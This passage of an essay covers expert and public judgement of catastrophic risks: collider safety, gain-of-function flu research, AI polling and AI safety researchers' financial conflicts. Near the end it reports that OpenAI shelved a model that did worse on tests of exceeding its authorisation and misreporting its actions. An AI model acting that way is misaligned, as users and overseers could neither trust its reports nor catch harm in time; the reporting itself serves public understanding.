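- They have no electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago.
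- They grow quickly inside the Earth but somehow spare white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even uncharged ones.

The last point rests on eight observed white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano identified. Given their mass, age and magnetic field, these stars should no longer exist if such black holes were dangerous. This argument is much better than the one from the Moon, because several separate ideas would all have to be wrong for it to fail.

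### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a very good argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument being sound. The chance that matters is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

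Suppose the report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from that possibility.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN physicists' argument about exploding stars took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for the collider. The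 Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe anything if it had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, the risk still came out below one in a trillion a year. Critics make mistakes too. Kent's paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, and the error went uncorrected for 12 years.

The formula is less helpful with the other unknown, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which nobody can measure. Lowering that chance from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million cuts the overall risk in the example from one in a million to two in a billion. A physicist might reasonably assume this chance is tiny, since a mistake in a proof that something is harmless does not make it harmful. Ord and colleagues replied that a tiny value needs its own argument. They calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC,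 and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low.

Ord and colleagues' reasoning rules out treating extremely small probabilities as forecasts. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. Ord and colleagues recommended independent replication, more than one line of argument, and a "red team" that tries to show the experiment is dangerous.

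### Who could review the physicists?

It is hard to find disinterested people to check whether a particle collider is safe. Johnson (2009) looked at this problem as a lawyer in *The Black Hole Case*. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, so most people who could check the safety case had something to lose if the collider did not run. Members of the Brookhaven panel had been planning experiments on the machine they were assessing. CERN employed at least four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety review. Johnson remarked that there would be an enormous scandal if a drug company relied on its own employees in this way to declare a drug safe.

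A physicist who privately doubted that the collider was safe would have had little reason to say so, even without the usual reputational pressure to agree with colleagues. The doubter would look foolish if the collider ran safely. If the warning stopped the collider, nobody would learn whether the danger was real, and the doubter would take the blame for ending the most exciting project in the field.

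Johnson thought he could see the effects in CERN's wording, which grew more certain even though the evidence had not improved. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". The review that relied on their work found "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the review as excluding any possibility of danger.

People outside particle physics had trouble getting their concerns considered. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government, published two objections to Giddings and Mangano's paper in 2008. According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano answered one and ignored the other. Courts were little help either, since CERN is immune from legal process in its host countries, and a judge in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction.

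Johnson proposed that judges should evaluate the people who assessed the risk instead of trying to settle the physics. They could ask whether the underlying theory was shaky, whether the work was prone to error, whether the group discouraged doubt, and whether its members stood to gain. These are sensible questions, and a layperson can answer most of them. But almost any small, specialised field would do badly on them, even if its experiments were harmless. Bad answers are therefore better evidence that a safety case needs another check than that an experiment should stop. Johnson thought the odds of a disaster were very slim.

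The critics did not stop either collider, and both have since run for many years without harm. But outside questions improved the safety case. Public concern prompted the reviews, Kent got the Brookhaven panel to withdraw a claim it could not support, and doubts about evaporation led to the much stronger argument from white dwarfs. Still, nearly all the people who found and repaired the gaps were physicists. Expertise without a strong stake in the particular machine helped most, and a lay board like Cambridge's would probably have struggled to supply it.

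### Gain-of-function research on influenza

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new abilities. The term covers much of ordinary biology, but the controversy is about experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen more contagious or more deadly. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread from person to person. The NIH had funded both teams, which hoped to learn how a pandemic might begin in nature and what warning signs to look for.

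The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the American government, recommended in December 2011 that journals publish the papers but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. In March the board reversed itself and voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

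The board had some good reasons to change its mind. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials had found no workable way to share the details only with the scientists who needed them. The government had also just issued its first policy for reviewing such research. But Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to favour publication and relied on speakers with an interest in the outcome. By then, the board could only decide about publication. The laboratories had already risked an accident, and no independent body had weighed that risk against the benefits beforehand.

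In 2014 two American public health researchers, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, tried to estimate the risk of an accident. Fouchier replied in 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker becomes infected | About 0.2% per laboratory per year, from American records of high-containment laboratories | Far lower, because his laboratory had extra equipment and procedures |
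| Chance that the infection then spreads widely | 5% to 60% | Far lower, because workers were vaccinated and could be treated and isolated |
| Result | A pandemic in 0.01% to 0.1% of laboratory-years | An infection that spreads less than once in 33 billion years |

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. If the chance of one is 0.1% a year, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how deadly the virus would be in people.

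The two estimates of how often an escape would happen differ by a factor of at least three million. Nearly all of the gap comes from how much each side assumed the safeguards reduce the risk. Uncertainty about how easily flu spreads in a city can't explain a gap that large, since Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure for spread was only 12 times their lowest. Suppose a laboratory has five safeguards that each stop nine accidents in ten. If they fail independently, only 1 accident in 100,000 gets past all of them. But if someone mislabels a live sample as harmless and posts it to another laboratory, that mistake bypasses most of the safeguards. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier's calculation left out such human error. In 2014 it emerged that an American government laboratory had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

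Their own figure may be too high for a well-run flu laboratory, because it rests on only four recorded infections, in laboratories that were mostly studying other organisms. But Fouchier's estimate is still a clear example of the problem that Ord and colleagues described. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument is wrong, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right in that case, the risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. That is about a thousandth of their lowest figure, so anyone who trusts Fouchier's safeguards that much can still regard the risk as small. If a pandemic killed 2 million to 1.4 billion people, this risk would mean 0.2 to 140 expected deaths a year.

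Both sides reached conclusions about the risk that suited them. Fouchier's research programme depended on the answer, while Lipsitch and Inglesby were already arguing for a moratorium. Supporters also said the experiments would help public health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, and critics answered that safer methods could provide much of the same information.

### From a funding pause to a ban

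In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of this research on influenza and two other viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a panel of federal officials to review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. The panel later cleared flu experiments by both teams, but the government did not announce the approvals or name the reviewers. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the panel was independent of the scientists and agencies that wanted the work to proceed. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025.

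On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. The NIH told grant holders that summer which work to end or suspend. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than a year after the order, and it replaced the 2024 policy, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

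The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen more contagious or better at evading immunity. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules focused on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on an experiment's possible consequences. Researchers must identify risky work themselves, and a new government board will review proposals that may qualify. The board will only advise the agency that would fund the work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The rules were due to take effect in mid-November 2026. They cover only federally supported research, a gap that Cambridge closed for recombinant DNA in 1977, and a working group is considering what to do about private laboratories.

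Many scientists dislike the policy, including some who have long wanted tighter rules. Lipsitch said it could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. It also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is usually treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent and treat disease. Its members have careers at stake, but the suspension of the tuberculosis projects suggests that their objection has some merit.

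Outsiders clearly improved one part of the process. Before 2011, scientists and their funders could start such an experiment without any special review of whether it might cause a pandemic, and now someone else has to consider that risk. It is less clear that outsiders have improved the decisions. The 2017 panel reviewed few projects and did so in secret, while the 2026 policy may block useful work that poses little danger. In August 2026, NIH also proposed replacing its 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines with rules for all biological hazards (NIH 2026). The agency held regional listening sessions before drafting the proposal and invited public comments until October, whereas Asilomar's organisers had mostly invited their own colleagues.

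## Do experts and the public want different things?

The Cambridge residents who studied recombinant DNA reached a view of its dangers close to the scientists' own. If experts and the public usually agreed like this, the public would lose very little by leaving catastrophic risks to specialists.

An engineer and a neighbour may disagree about a reactor because they differ over facts, such as how likely it is to leak, or over values, such as whether one accident that kills a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one each. They may also agree on the facts and values but want different things only because the engineer earns a salary from the reactor. Surveys often don't separate these reasons, because respondents asked how risky nuclear power is must each decide what counts as risk.

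### Slovic's rankings of hazards

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people in Oregon to rate thirty activities and technologies by the risk of death they posed to American society. The respondents were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students and 25 members of a business and professional club. Fifteen risk assessment specialists from around the country rated the same list. The rankings became famous after Slovic published them in *Science* in 1987. In the table, 1 is the riskiest.

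| | League of Women Voters | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The laypeople's ratings did so much less. League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all thirty activities in an average year, so a belief that reactors were killing many people does not explain the difference. But they also thought a particularly disastrous year could be about a hundred times as deadly. Part of the disagreement was therefore about facts, namely how likely a reactor accident was and how bad it could be.

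Slovic attributed much of the rest to *dread*. People rated a hazard as riskier, and wanted stricter rules for it, if they felt they couldn't control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if some people bore the risk while others got the benefit. An expert who counts deaths per year leaves all of this out. A patient chooses to have an X-ray and benefits from it, while a family living beside a nuclear waste store may not have chosen the risk or benefited from it.

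The public worries more than experts about some sources of radiation and less about others. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that surveys in the United States and elsewhere have consistently found that the public thinks nuclear power and nuclear waste are riskier than most radiation experts do. But the public worries less than the experts about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. Slovic argued that such attitudes contain wisdom as well as error, whereas Sunstein attributed more of them to error.

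The original rankings are weak evidence of how engineers' views differ from the public's, because the fifteen experts included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and presumably few of them had a stake in nuclear power. In 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks more accurately. They also noted that the studies rarely controlled for differences in age, sex and education between the groups.

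### AI experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, is the largest recent comparison for AI. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences on subjects from engineering to business and ethics.

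| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
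| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but they wanted regulation almost as much.

Experts and the public disagree partly about facts, such as whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, but 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected fewer for truck drivers. The gap in expected personal benefit, however, may not be a disagreement. An AI developer and a cashier could hold the same beliefs about the technology, and both could be right that it will help the developer and harm the cashier.

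Men in both groups were more optimistic than women, and the figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. This imbalance explains very little of the gap between experts and the public. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of experts who expected AI to be good for the country would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Among women alone, 36% of experts and 12% of the public expected this.

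The expert figures describe only the people who replied, and both surveys are more than two years old. Most of the questions were also about everyday effects, so the answers are weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk either group would accept.

### What Americans want in 2026

More recent polls have asked directly about the pace of AI. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

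*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers. Only about half gave innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer gave it to competition with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll published the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

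Support for regulation is high and still rising.

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share choosing "too little" rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July.
- The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". In March, 74% said it was not, up from 69% in April 2025.
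- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, puts the share who want more regulation at 66%, six points higher than in December 2025. Only 12% want less.

Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked about the same thing at almost the same time in early 2026, yet their results differed by nine points. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but Annenberg, unlike Quinnipiac, also offered a middle answer, which 26% of its respondents chose.

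### How much the wording matters

Wording matters much more when the question is about banning advanced AI. The best demonstration is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey that offered 1,007 likely voters different pairs of policies for the most advanced systems. The ban would have stopped anything more powerful than today's AI until research proved it safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
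|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Most people seem to want binding rules, and will accept a ban if the only alternative is doing nothing. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully report that voters side with them by more than three to one, depending on the alternatives offered.

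In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This policy is close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards. Unlike the ban, it lets companies go beyond today's systems if they stay below human level, but that probably doesn't explain a 61-point difference. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a figure between these two, with over half of voters opposed to companies building superintelligent AI.

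The institute favours stronger AI regulation and recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. But the comparison between its own questions doesn't depend much on who was in the sample, and the institute also published the results that were awkward for supporters of a ban.

A pollster can also attach a reason to each option. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters chose between careful development to manage potential risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The China argument is probably the strongest popular case for speed, so this result is better evidence of caution than one from a question that mentioned only the dangers.

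Fear of the worst outcomes is widespread too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But people can be concerned about a 1 in 10,000 chance or a 1 in 10 chance, so the question doesn't measure what probability of disaster they would accept in return for better medicine or a higher income. Most polls therefore show the direction of the gap between experts and the public but not its size.

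### Which experts?

AI specialists also disagree with each other, sometimes more than they disagree with the public. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and received 111 replies. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average rating.

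| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Respondents who saw future AI as a controllable tool also tended to think the risks were overstated and to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who saw future AI as an agent that might resist control tended to want more caution. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether a system will resist being switched off, rather than about values.

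Overall, 23% of respondents wanted developers to build more powerful systems as fast as possible, 28% wanted AGI soon but not that fast, 42% wanted it "eventually, but not soon", and 7% never wanted it. Among industry respondents, 36% chose "as fast as possible", while three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually". These last two figures are uncertain because there were only 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and not all of them seem to have answered this question.

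Many of the experts knew little about the danger. About 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't show that reading would change a sceptic's mind.

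MIT's 2026 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing the group's answers. Assuming nobody takes new precautions, the specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put all 24 above 5%.

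These figures are less alarming than they sound, because under the study's definition, any event that caused more than $100 billion in damage was a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina would qualify, so the experts were clearly not forecasting 18 separate chances of human extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but the risks overlap, so the implied probability is lower.

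They also judged the public and AI users most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. This could lead to a disagreement about who gains and who loses, even if everyone accepts the same probabilities.

Field cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts in which about 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Participants had months to debate and were rewarded for persuading each other, but their estimates hardly changed. The superforecasters had less to gain from alarm than people who study AI risk,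 but they also knew less about AI, so we can't tell from the gap which group was biased.

Some of the people building AI have since moved closer to the public's view. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies developing the most powerful models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

### Whether information closes the gap

If the public is cautious mainly because it is misinformed, people who learn more should come to agree with the experts. Deliberative polls test this by surveying a random sample of citizens, giving them balanced information and time to question experts, and then surveying them again.

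In 2017 South Korea's government let 471 citizens decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The citizens studied the question for about a month and met for a final three days.

| | Finish the reactors | Abandon them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Last survey | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When the organisers asked everyone to choose, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, as the nuclear engineers wanted. Support grew mostly because information helped undecided people make up their minds. Among those who had an opinion at the start, 57% already wanted to finish the reactors. Most of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, which the industry opposed. The government accepted both conclusions.

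Public deliberation on AI has mostly addressed narrower questions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots, including how human-like a chatbot should be. Even a large change of opinion on that would reveal little about whether informed citizens want companies to build much more powerful systems. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens in 2024 to discuss AI more broadly, but the panel's purpose was to write recommendations for European leaders, not to measure how learning about AI changed its members' views.

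Ordinary surveys offer indirect, mixed evidence. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who didn't use it. Familiarity may reduce caution a little, though people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans who knew more about AI were more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman systems. Field similarly found that specialists who knew more about AI safety were more worried. How cautious people are about AI probably depends more on what they learn about it than on how much they learn.

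This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the briefing. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, told survey respondents about problems with existing AI programs before asking their views on policy. For example, it told them that some programs had "violated regulations, though they were not instructed to do so". The statement is fair, but a briefing that mentioned only such problems would probably produce different answers from one about medical discoveries. Organisers can reduce this danger by having opposing sides write and check the material, as South Korea did, although they may still argue about which experts count as independent.

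Sponsors of citizens' forums can also ignore the results. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. An AI company that sponsors a citizens' forum makes an even weaker commitment, since voters can't remove its management for disregarding the outcome.

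### Where the public is more cautious, and where it is less

The public is clearly more cautious than AI experts as a whole about AI's effect on jobs, human relationships and the country. It also seems more cautious than people in the industry about the pace of development. The public and experts barely differ on inaccurate information, bias and the need for regulation. The public was less worried than AI experts about truck drivers' jobs, just as it worries less than radiation experts about X-rays and radon.

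The public seems closer to safety researchers than to other AI specialists on the risk of losing control of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that the risk was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. In Field's sample, 43% thought the catastrophic risks of AI were overstated, but the safety researchers strongly disagreed. The two surveys asked different questions, and the public may not have the same dangers in mind as the researchers. Still, the common view that the public is frightened and specialists are calm fits nuclear power in the 1970s much better than it fits AI.

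Most Americans don't seem to object to delegation itself. Navigator Research found that they most trust independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. Only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, and AP-NORC found that 39% trust neither political party to handle it well. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts also had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

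## AI safety researchers' pay, shares and careers

Experts who work at AI companies may trust those companies more than university experts do because they know them better, because people who distrust a company rarely apply to work there, or because their own money depends on the companies' success. Surveys can't separate these reasons. The financial stakes became easier to describe in late 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public and had to disclose much about who owns it.

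### Shares, grants and friendships

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026). Safety researchers also receive shares, which gives them a conflict of interest. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so any researchers among them who wanted to end the conflict would have to wait.

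Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the offer price, each holding was worth roughly $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, but the pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. A founder who kept the pledge would still own about $4 billion of shares, and would lose $400 million if the price fell by 10%. Giving the shares away would hardly affect the founders' power. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to use those votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

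A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so the trust is the main part of the company's structure meant to remove the conflict of interest. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation scheme, in which the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated the employees' own pledges at about $23 billion when the shares traded near $95. This averages almost $9 million per participant, though early employees probably account for most of the total. A researcher who has promised shares to a malaria charity no longer stands to gain personally from them, but still has a good reason to want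 a high share price. If the company matches the gift three for one, the charity loses four dollars for every dollar the donor's own gift falls in value.

Share-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. That December the company advertised for a head of preparedness, to oversee its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The British government's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000.

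A single safety decision puts only a small part of this money at risk. If a researcher owns $5 million of shares and delaying a model would lower the price by 2%, the delay would cost the researcher $100,000. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, which would have cost the same person $425,000. But a researcher who concluded that the company should stop building frontier models might lose most of the $5 million and their job. If financial interests affect judgement, they should therefore have more effect on whether researchers think the company should build such models at all than on whether they think it should delay a particular one.

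Safety researchers outside AI companies often depend on funding from people who invested in those companies. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a leading funder of AI safety research. One of its founders, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and funds many safety groups.

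Anthropic's employees could soon become bigger donors than either. By TechCrunch's figures, their pledges and the company's match came to about $76 billion. If 2% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.5 billion. An organisation hoping for a share might hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

People in the field also move between these organisations and know each other well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit and then became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Some of this movement is useful, because governments need people who understand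 how companies train large models, but it also creates the conditions Kwak blamed for cultural capture in banking.

Readers of Transformer, a publication about AI, have argued over how closed AI safety research is. One wrote that even a small research group usually depends on a larger funder or a company. Others replied that the field now recruits well beyond its original social circles and includes universities, start-ups and government institutes. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for how many researchers depend on particular funders or companies.

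### The case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He defends such moves in detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had written about AI risk from a distance for years, and wanted to learn what putting his ideas into practice would take. Outsiders who criticise a document like Claude's can't train a model on a draft, see what goes wrong and rewrite it.

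Carlsmith also argues that a company building the most powerful systems can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation better than outsiders can. A company's warnings may also carry more weight than a campaigner's because, as in the model of biased advice, a warning is most informative when it comes from somebody who would prefer to go ahead.

There is some evidence that a careful company can influence its rivals. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to tests of what its models could do. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government had also asked companies for such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. But even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which calls that strategy deeply flawed, accepts that Anthropic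 has probably improved some rivals' safety practices and that commercial success brings influence over policy.

Some people who want to slow AI down think safety researchers should work only outside the companies. Carlsmith replies that a slowdown mainly gives people more time, which somebody has to use to make the systems safer. He adds that researchers inside the companies can help bring about a slowdown, for example by providing evidence that it is needed. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

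He also concedes dangers, including distorted views, pressure not to speak out, and too many safety researchers working at one company. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, since he might have to judge whether further training was safe.

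The commenter has a good point, because the insiders' argument is about access, which doesn't require shares. A company could pay the people who judge its models in cash, or in a fund that doesn't hold AI companies. It might have to pay more to attract them, but that would be a small expense for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Insiders also say that safety staff do stop releases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

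Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it did only what it was authorised to do, and the other tested how it reported its actions. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is dangerous because its users may not find out until after it has caused harm.

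OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is evidence in the insiders' favor. Their tests found a problem before the public had the model, and the company gave up a planned launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

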